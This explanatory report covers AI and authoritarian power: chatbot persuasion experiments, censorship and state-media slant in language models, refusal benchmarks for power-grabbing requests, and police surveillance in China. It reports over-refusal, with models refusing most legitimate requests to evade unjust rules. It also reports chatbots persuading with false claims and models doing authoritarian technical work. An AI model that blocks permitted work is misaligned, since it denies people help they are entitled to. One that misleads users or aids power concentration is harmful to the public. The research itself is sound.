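Until recently, a campaign could broadcast one message to millions of voters or send people to talk with them individually, but it could not hold individual conversations with millions. Chatbots make long individual conversations cheap. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk, for only three to five rounds, with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

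About 2,300 Americans took part. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100, while Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate in those countries moved by around 10 points. Americans moved less, perhaps because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

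Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. The chatbots mostly relied on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were wrong. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides, even when instructed to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have been more guarded than people who ask a chatbot a question.

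### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways a ruler could spend money to make AI more persuasive: buying a bigger model, collecting data on citizens, or training a model specially to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation.

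Conversing with a chatbot changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Ten times as much computing power in a model's original training predicted only about 1.6 points more persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed by 3.5 points despite being about the same size, because OpenAI had given them different *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a model answers.

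Telling the model about a participant's opinions, age or party increased persuasion even less, by under half a point on average and never more than one. This result conflicts with the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses. Surveillance could still help a ruler decide whom to contact or punish, but the experiments give little reason to think it would make the arguments much more persuasive.

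Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions, such as to tell moving stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or supply as many facts as possible. Telling the model to supply facts worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to moral values was less persuasive than giving it no strategy.

For special training, the researchers built a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts which reply will change a person's mind most. The chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points of persuasion to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A government without a leading AI company or an opposition group with little money could therefore build an effective persuader.

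But the more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the best methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be false.

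Persuasion seemed to depend on how many claims a model made, not on whether they were false. One model was no more persuasive when told to invent facts than when given the ordinary instruction. A government with a good record could fill a conversation with true claims, but one with a bad record would run out of them sooner and have to invent the rest.

### AI against debaters and professional canvassers

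A ruler who already employs skilled propagandists gains little from an AI that is only more persuasive than the average person. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited some of the strongest human persuaders they could find to compete with AI. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which.

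The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues for the experiments, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Other persuaders were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were professional canvassers hired from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

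| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made 54 percent more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people the researchers tested in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

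The AI normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and less informative.

So the AI seems to be more persuasive mostly because it writes more. That advantage might shrink or vanish if a ruler used AI outside text, because speech is slower than reading, and a canvasser on a doorstep has a face and perhaps a local accent. The canvassers were also strangers to the people they wrote to, whereas much persuasion comes from friends and relatives. The chat platform may have held them back further, because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

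The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In Guriev and Treisman's model, an incompetent leader has to pay to make propaganda convincing. These results are the best evidence so far that AI could lower that cost, at least for people who are willing to stay for a whole conversation and don't know who is behind it.

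In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' company had raised money for that charity for seven years. Persuading people to give an extra 21 pence is still much easier than changing their votes, let alone getting them to attend a banned rally.

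Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

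### Comparing the sizes

These studies measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Influence | What the researchers measured | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Access to NTV, Russia, 1999 | Votes for the government's party | 8.9 points lower |
| Chatbot for Harris, United States, 2024 (Lin and colleagues) | Trump supporters' preference, from 0 to 100 | 3.9 points |
| Chatbot for a candidate, Canada and Poland, 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | Opponents' preference, from 0 to 100 | About 10 points |
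| Average chatbot, Britain, 2024–25 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | 9.4 points |
| Newer chatbots, Britain, 2025–26 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | About 13 points at once, 1.9 after five to ten months |

The Russian figure is the most impressive, even though it isn't the largest. It measures actual votes across whole towns, including people who never watched the channel. The chatbot figures cover only people who talked to the chatbot, and they measure positions on a scale. If everyone in a group moves 4 points on a 100-point scale, most of them will still vote the same way, because only those near the middle change sides. If one person in 25 swings from total opposition to total support, the average also moves 4 points, but 4 percent of the group changes sides.

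Some participants in the policy experiments switched from opposing a policy to supporting it. In the 2026 study, 48 percent of those who began as opponents supported the policy after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of people. But many people had no firm view on these policy questions. People have usually thought much more about whom to vote for, and the small effects Lin and colleagues found in the United States suggest that a long, well-publicised campaign leaves less room for persuasion.

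The other difference is that NTV's viewers could watch it every evening until the election, while most chatbot studies measured opinion minutes after the last message. Roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 studies, and about a seventh remained in the longer follow-up of 2026. The models and questions differed, so these figures show the decline only roughly, but a conversation a year before an election would probably have very little effect on it.

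### Why a few points can matter

Karol Nawrocki won the 2025 Polish presidential election with 50.9 percent of the vote to Rafał Trzaskowski's 49.1 percent. Each voter who switched from Nawrocki to Trzaskowski would have narrowed the gap by two votes, so fewer than one voter in a hundred would have had to switch to reverse the result.

On a generous reading of the American results, a chatbot could make 4 of every 100 people it talks with change sides. To change the result in Poland, it would have had to talk with more than a fifth of all voters shortly before they voted. If it had reached 5 percent of them, it would have moved only 0.2 percent of the vote. A campaign's reach matters as much as its persuasiveness, and reach varies far more. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about online content generally.

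A ruler who wants to entrench power may need a supermajority, not just a win. Orbán's two-thirds majority in 2014 had no seat to spare, so slightly fewer votes in a few close districts would have left him unable to change the constitution without opposition support. A ruler who has already changed the election rules in his favor may need persuasion only to gain the last percentage point or two of the vote.

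### Getting people to talk at all

The British participants had signed up for paid surveys, and most stayed much longer than the required two exchanges. Campaigns cannot pay millions of voters to discuss policy for a quarter of an hour. Perhaps few people would answer an unexpected political message from a stranger's chatbot, and those who did may be unusually interested in politics and harder to persuade.

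Another difficulty is that a party's own chatbot will mostly attract people who already support the party, and it can do little more than remind them to vote. Opponents are the people it could persuade most, but they have the least reason to open it. Chen and Yang found the same obstacle with the uncensored internet, which most students ignored until somebody gave them a reason to look. Free access to a persuasive chatbot could attract just as little interest.

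There is little evidence from real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, including a case study that the company Convos published in 2026 about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Convos has an interest in making its product look effective, so an independent measurement would be much more credible. A proper test would be to randomly choose which voters or districts an AI contacts and then compare turnout or results. Until someone publishes such a test, the effects measured in the laboratory are better treated as an upper limit for a single conversation than as a forecast.

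However, people can encounter political persuasion without seeking it out. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. Somebody who asks for help with a tax form might then ask why taxes rose. If the chatbot leans towards the government, it can repeatedly reach people who would never open a party's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. For a ruler, this may be the most important unknown in the subject, because a small effect that lasts as long as people keep using the product could be more useful than a large one that soon fades.

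### Competing persuaders and a single one

In a free election, each side can use the same technology. Suppose the government and the opposition each have a chatbot that talks with 30 percent of voters and persuades 4 in 100 of them to change sides. Each wins over 1.2 percent of the electorate, so the result doesn't change. Some voters may also be better informed because they have heard the best case from both sides.

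The two sides' efforts rarely cancel out completely. If the opposition's chatbot is only half as persuasive, the government gains a net 0.6 percent. A richer campaign can also reach more people, and a company that supplies both sides could favour one by deciding what its models can be used to argue for. Still, competition limits the damage, because every improvement that becomes widely available helps both sides.

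If the government blocks the opposition's chatbot and keeps its own, it gains the full 1.2 percent, which changes the gap between the two sides by 2.4 points, without any improvement in the technology. The block also removes a source of correction, a benefit this calculation leaves out. A false claim about unemployment survives only if nobody corrects it, and participants in the British experiments could not do so by themselves. Argyle observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that persuasion works as democracy needs it to only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

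The Russian election shows how much such a monopoly could help a government before AI. The state's channels already reached almost everyone, and they were apparently quite effective where no other national channel contradicted them. A single competing channel was enough to reduce the government's vote by almost nine percentage points. This suggests that controlling the channels matters more than the quality of the message, and it fits the theory that propaganda and censorship strengthen each other.

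A government would find it hard to monopolise the models. The small model in the 2025 experiments is freely available, and an activist could run something like it on a good laptop. Messaging networks, app stores and the default assistant on a phone are easier to control, since a few companies run them and need the state's permission to operate. Even an excellent chatbot would be of little use to an opposition that had no way to deliver it to people.

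When a ruler controls all the information people receive, they may stop believing it. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that participants knew belonged to a government they distrusted. Studies have found that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, but a label saying it came from a government ministry is a much stronger warning. A ruler would therefore do best with an assistant that seems independent and is accurate about almost everything outside the ruler's propaganda.

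## Tests of AI systems for political slant, obedience and refusal

A ruler who wants an assistant that seems independent only needs to influence a company that builds one. A small team at that company has four points at which it can change what the assistant tells millions of people.

The people who choose a model's training text decide which accounts of the world it learns from. During post-training, human raters or other AI systems score the model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Once the product is running, the company can add hidden instructions (a *system prompt*) that the model receives before the user's question. A separate filter can block a question or remove an answer.

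| Point of control | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| Training text | Whether the model can complete distinctive phrases from a suspect source, though the full collection is usually secret |
| Post-training | Which questions get slanted answers or refusals, but rarely who wanted them |
| Hidden instructions | A sudden change in the answers, if somebody was already asking the same questions regularly |
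| Output filters | An error message or a vanishing answer, and sometimes a difference from the same model running elsewhere |

Showing that a model is slanted is much easier than showing why. A model may fail to mention a scandal because the company trained it not to, or because its training text left the scandal out, and the user sees the same answer in either case.

### Owners and governments that changed a chatbot

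In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models* that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic. They also mention that Google suspended its Gemini model's generation of pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Users caught both problems because the results were so odd, but an instruction to describe one minister slightly more favourably would be much harder to notice.

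The clearest record of a government shaping the political output of AI systems comes from China. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the internet regulator publicly reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable sources of training data, and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic material.

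Bad publicity pushed the American companies to correct themselves, but a Chinese company has the opposite incentive, because the regulator can fine it or shut it down for censoring too little.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media.

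| Model, asked in Chinese | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, in 8 to 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer like that may do more harm than a refusal, which at least shows the user that something is missing.

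Decades of censorship have removed a good deal from the Chinese internet, so Chinese training text could explain some of this. It seems unlikely to explain most of it, because models would then do much better in English, and switching languages made far less difference than switching between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse or more cautious overall. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which may be why it answered more. Pan and Xu say that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

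In a later study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why models refuse. They wrote lawful, non-violent political requests and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version. These models also refused help with organising people more often than help with expressing an opinion, even when the request was for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

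This is nearly the distinction that human censors made in King, Pan and Roberts's experiment, but the models also refused some requests to write criticism that involved no organising, even though they could tell the two apart when asked to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. The state learns something useful from complaints, but a company gains nothing by allowing them and risks punishment if it allows the wrong one. If so, censorship by chatbot could deprive a ruler of some of the information that a more tolerant censor preserves.

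Censorship through model refusals would also be harder to see, because researchers can count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal. A model can refuse to translate a leaflet or plan a meeting, and social media censors have no way to withhold that kind of help.

Simple refusal rates can miss political slant. When Liu and colleagues compared matched sets of harmful political and non-political requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on the political ones. That difference could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5 percent of requests in English, compared with 1.2 and 3.9 percent for two OpenAI models, but its refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom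 of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

This also happens outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. It also notes that a model sometimes declines simply because it does not recognise the person.

### How one country's restrictions reach users elsewhere

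A filter on a company's own servers affects only people who use that service. Restrictions trained into the model itself during post-training remain wherever the model is used, including in products that foreign companies build on it. Liu and colleagues cannot separate the two, but they found the extra caution about China even among models that anyone can download, so at least some of it probably stays with the model.

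American products may also reflect other countries' speech laws. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) explains that it sent the requests from Australia through Google's and Microsoft's standard services, hosted mostly in the United States. Neither country bans mocking a foreign president, but the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14 percent for five that do not, according to Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*.

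The Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy" and says it may not be deliberate. The models may have learned that criticism of certain leaders gets people into trouble and treated it as dangerous for everyone. This would still benefit those leaders, because their exiled critics would get less help than critics of a democratic government.

### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer. Waight and colleagues tested this in six studies, most of them about China, where they could identify about 730,000 newspaper and app articles that the state had scripted or selected.

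They first searched a large public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

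The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of them, which suggests that those phrases were in the training data.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta. Almost 80 percent of the time, a version trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

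Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, but about 50 percent when the question was not about China. Questions from real users gave similar results. In countries with less press freedom, models also described the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language.

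Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated its main tests on current models. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages. *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (Jin, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) also reports that questions in Mandarin draw more authoritarian-leaning answers.

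These comparisons show the direction of the slant much better than its size, because a judge who prefers one answer 75 percent of the time may be reacting to small differences. Chinese text might also be more favourable to China without state influence. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state media influence is the one explanation that fits all six.

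If this is right, competition between AI companies offers less protection than it seems to, because rival assistants trained on the same web pages can share a slant. The ruler pays nothing beyond what the state press already costs, and the user gets the government's view from an American product whose maker has no reason to favour it.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

The danger discussed so far is an assistant that misleads the public. A ruler could also use one as staff to draft laws, sort files or plan campaigns, so it also matters whether the assistant would comply with such requests.

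Some developers publish a *model specification*, a document describing how their AI should behave. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution and uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's most relevant passage. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request.

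OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to settle, within fixed limits, whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also states that its models should not erode civic participation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want AI's benefits or control to be "concentrated in the hands of a few", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles oppose the concentration of power in a few companies. The last two statements are mainly about who gets to use and shape AI. They matter, but a minister with the same access as everyone else could still ask for help in weakening a court.

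A specification states how a developer intends a model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, so only testing can show what a model will do.

### How often models refuse

In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a system to identify protest organisers. Hall reports in *The Dictatorship Eval* that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request with an openly stated purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

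Milder, official-sounding language made all five models somewhat more compliant. Spreading a request over several messages made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4, but Grok resisted far less and DeepSeek complied with everything. The worst results came from routine technical jobs on software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the surrounding material. All five models did almost all of this work, though a few noted a concern before carrying on.

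Other AI models scored Hall's results, and he had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. The models tested have also changed since. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. It argues that the most resistant models are becoming too cautious to be useful.

*PowerBench*, from October 2026, covers more models, and its requests are much more ordinary. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings from offices to governments, and sent them to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. None specified a method, so a model could not refuse because the method was illegal. Another 192 requests shifted no power but touched on other things that models tend to refuse.

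| What the user wants | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make somebody else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power but often triggers refusal | 20.3% |

All 24 models had refusal rates in that order across the three kinds of power request. They also refused requests to take power from somebody more often when more people stood to lose, from 14 percent of the time for an individual to 41 percent for a whole society. So the models respond to something like the right feature, but they still helped with most of the largest power grabs.

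The models' responses depended much less on how powerful the user already was. Martorell and colleagues compared newcomers, established figures and dominant ones, and found no clear difference within any of the three kinds of request and only a slight one when they combined them. This is a serious gap for entrenchment, because taking power from an opponent may mean winning an election if the user is a newcomer, but preventing one if the user is already president.

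Users who said they were AI agents were refused more often than humans who made the same requests. This could matter if governments start using AI agents to do their work, although an agent does not have to say that it is one.

The single-message format doesn't capture how real work builds up gradually, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models use before they answer. Models that refused many power requests also tended to refuse many other requests, so a high score may reflect general caution more than any understanding of power.

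General caution also has a political downside. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of various models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75 percent of the time, even though the requests posed no separate safety risk. In most cases they identified what was wrong with the rule, but they usually refused anyway.

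A blog post on *Blind Refusal* compares this with Hall's results. Models favour whoever is already in charge if they do an authoritarian government's technical work but won't help a citizen avoid its rules. Training models to refuse more often could make that worse unless they also learn to distinguish between these two kinds of request.

### Why the wrong is hard to see in a single request

Most of the work that keeps a ruler in power is ordinary politics, such as writing slogans for candidates, briefings for lobbyists and draft laws for ministers. Hungary's last two governments have both used age limits to remove judges, and someone had to draft those provisions. An AI model must do some of this work to be useful to any parliament, but a model that did all of it would have helped Viktor Orbán at every step of entrenching his power.

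The harm may also be spread over so many requests that none looks wrong. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out that one AI-written comment on a proposed regulation is harmless, but millions can swamp the officials who have to read them. Each of Orbán's changes in Hungary could also be defended on its own, and a model that handled one of them would have no information about the others.

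People inside a government usually know more than that. The officers who delayed the helicopters in Seoul did so after the president had declared martial law on television. A model that approves flight plans might have no information beyond the request, and the sender could lie about its purpose.

A developer can look for patterns across many conversations, which a model answering one of them cannot do. But this requires monitoring what customers ask, and it doesn't work if a government runs the model on its own computers. A refusal also achieves little if another model will comply. In *PowerBench*, the average refusal rate for power requests ranged from 1 percent for the most permissive model to 35 percent for the strictest, so a ruler who did not need the best model would have plenty of models to choose from.

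Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) nevertheless recommends that model specifications forbid help with coups. The report, from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is mostly about future systems that could replace soldiers and officials. Those systems would presumably have far more information about what they were taking part in than a chatbot gets from a single question, so a rule against helping would be easier to apply.

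### Who decides what is legitimate

A model that refuses to help with illegitimate uses of power has to apply someone's idea of legitimacy, which at present is the developer's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this "normative centralization". When a government buys an AI system with built-in rules, some authority over public decisions passes from elected officials to the company that set those rules.

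This became a practical dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hall takes both sides seriously. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be normal administration or the start of censorship, and voters have never authorised an AI company to decide which. But a tool that obeys every official will also obey those who abuse their power.

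The constitution says Claude should refuse even Anthropic, which is meant to answer part of this worry. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, trains Claude and can revise both. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling the document a constitution obscures where the power over Claude's behaviour lies. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* adds that the constitution instructs the model but doesn't protect users, who have no way to object when the model goes wrong. The legal scholar Yuval Shany is more positive, and in an article posted by the University of Oxford he credits the constitution with making Claude's decisions more open to scrutiny in an industry where secrecy is normal.

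Some refusals require very little political judgement. Hardly anyone would object to a model refusing to design a system for persecuting dissidents, and a published rule against such help applies equally to every government. Refusals to help with contested laws and reforms are much more open to objection, because the developer's own politics could decide who gets help.

Outsiders can at least check whether a model treats both sides alike. Martorell and colleagues did this for countries by swapping the nationalities in otherwise identical requests. Models were slightly more willing to help people take power from the United States than to help Americans take it from others, and this was equally true of American and Chinese models. The largest difference in refusal rates between the American and Chinese sides was under 2 percentage points, and nothing suggests that any developer intended it.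 The same test with rival parties instead of countries would show whether a model favours the government or the opposition.

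## How governments already use AI to watch, censor and administer

Governments were buying AI for political control well before chatbots could draft laws. Chinese police forces signed thousands of contracts for facial recognition in the 2010s. China's finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts, which let economists compare police purchases with local unrest.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

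*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that went to 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police forces and other security bodies had signed about 28,000 of the contracts with these firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system that covered at least 30 million people. The paper measured unrest using GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports, which recorded 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020.

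They then followed each prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests the police were mostly reacting to it.

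A year after buying the software, police forces also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The software seems to have replaced some of the people a ruler would otherwise need on the street, while increasing the need for people who can interpret its results.

Finding out whether the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could show the most unrest in the places with the most facial recognition, even if the technology worked very well.

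### Using the weather to test whether it worked

Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. A thunderstorm can keep people away from a demonstration, and a flood can give them a reason to hold one. The economists used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures. Weather makes little difference when nobody has a reason to protest, so they let its effect depend on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They could then estimate how much unrest the weather should have encouraged in each prefecture and quarter.

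They then found that favourable weather increased unrest less where the police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of the technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. If favourable weather added eight incidents in a prefecture with average facial recognition, it would add about six in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce it. That makes sense if the police gained more from identifying people than from filming them.

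AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so it seems unlikely that the result arises because modern, well-run local governments buy more AI and also have less unrest. If each protest had led to a general crackdown, past unrest alone might have weakened the effect of the weather, but it did not.

Weather alone barely predicts unrest in these data, so the results rely on combining weather with unrest elsewhere. If some regions join national waves of protest more readily for reasons related to their climate, that tendency could look like an effect of the weather.

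The procedure also splits the data at random. In the main version, which also used the weather to estimate how strongly unrest drives police purchases, the result was about 0.38 standard deviations. The median over 100 random splits was 0.24, much closer to the 0.2 from the simpler comparison.

A more serious problem is that the amount of facial recognition, unlike the weather, is not random. A police force that bought a lot of it may also have recruited informers or visited known activists at home. Allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result, but informers would probably not appear in the hiring figures. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the usual margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half.

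Only about a quarter of the incidents of unrest in the study were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The study counted incidents from news reports, so the data would understate unrest if police with better surveillance also became better at keeping incidents out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that China's censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the study's counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control. The first point fits poorly with King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors deleted social media posts about crowds, although censors may treat news reports differently.

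The evidence that police bought facial recognition in response to unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data also predate today's language models, which do a very different job from recognising faces.

### How police contracts helped the firms

A ruler who suppresses dissent might also discourage inventors. Beraja and colleagues tested this by studying firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, though they infer the motive from the timing.

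Two years later, these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. This is probably because a police contract brings a firm money and a great deal of data, both of which it can use to build other products. The firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government in a place with similar unrest. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out.

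These figures count registered products, many of which are probably small improvements. The advantage over firms with other government contracts falls from about ten products to four after adjusting for firm and contract size, and in one version of the analysis, that smaller difference could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that political control held the industry back. If the effect is real, each round of unrest helps pay for better surveillance, which the firms can then sell to other governments.

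### Six systems in six countries

The Chinese study covers one technology in one country. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from countries with very different governments. It follows each system through ten stages, including the original idea, procurement, testing, launch and oversight. Its sources include audits, contracts, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

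| System | Purpose | What happened to the checks on it |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading car number plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but often enter a vague one |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion under a patchwork of recommendations |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Finding possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | The city dropped it after bias audits |
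| Lavender, Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | The military says analysts verify targets, but journalists reported checks of about 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Combining data on residents of Xinjiang to flag supposed threats | Little is public about any oversight |
| Sfera, Russia | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro | The law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence work |

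Lavender is a wartime targeting system, so it offers little evidence about how rulers stay in office. The other five deal with a government's own residents.

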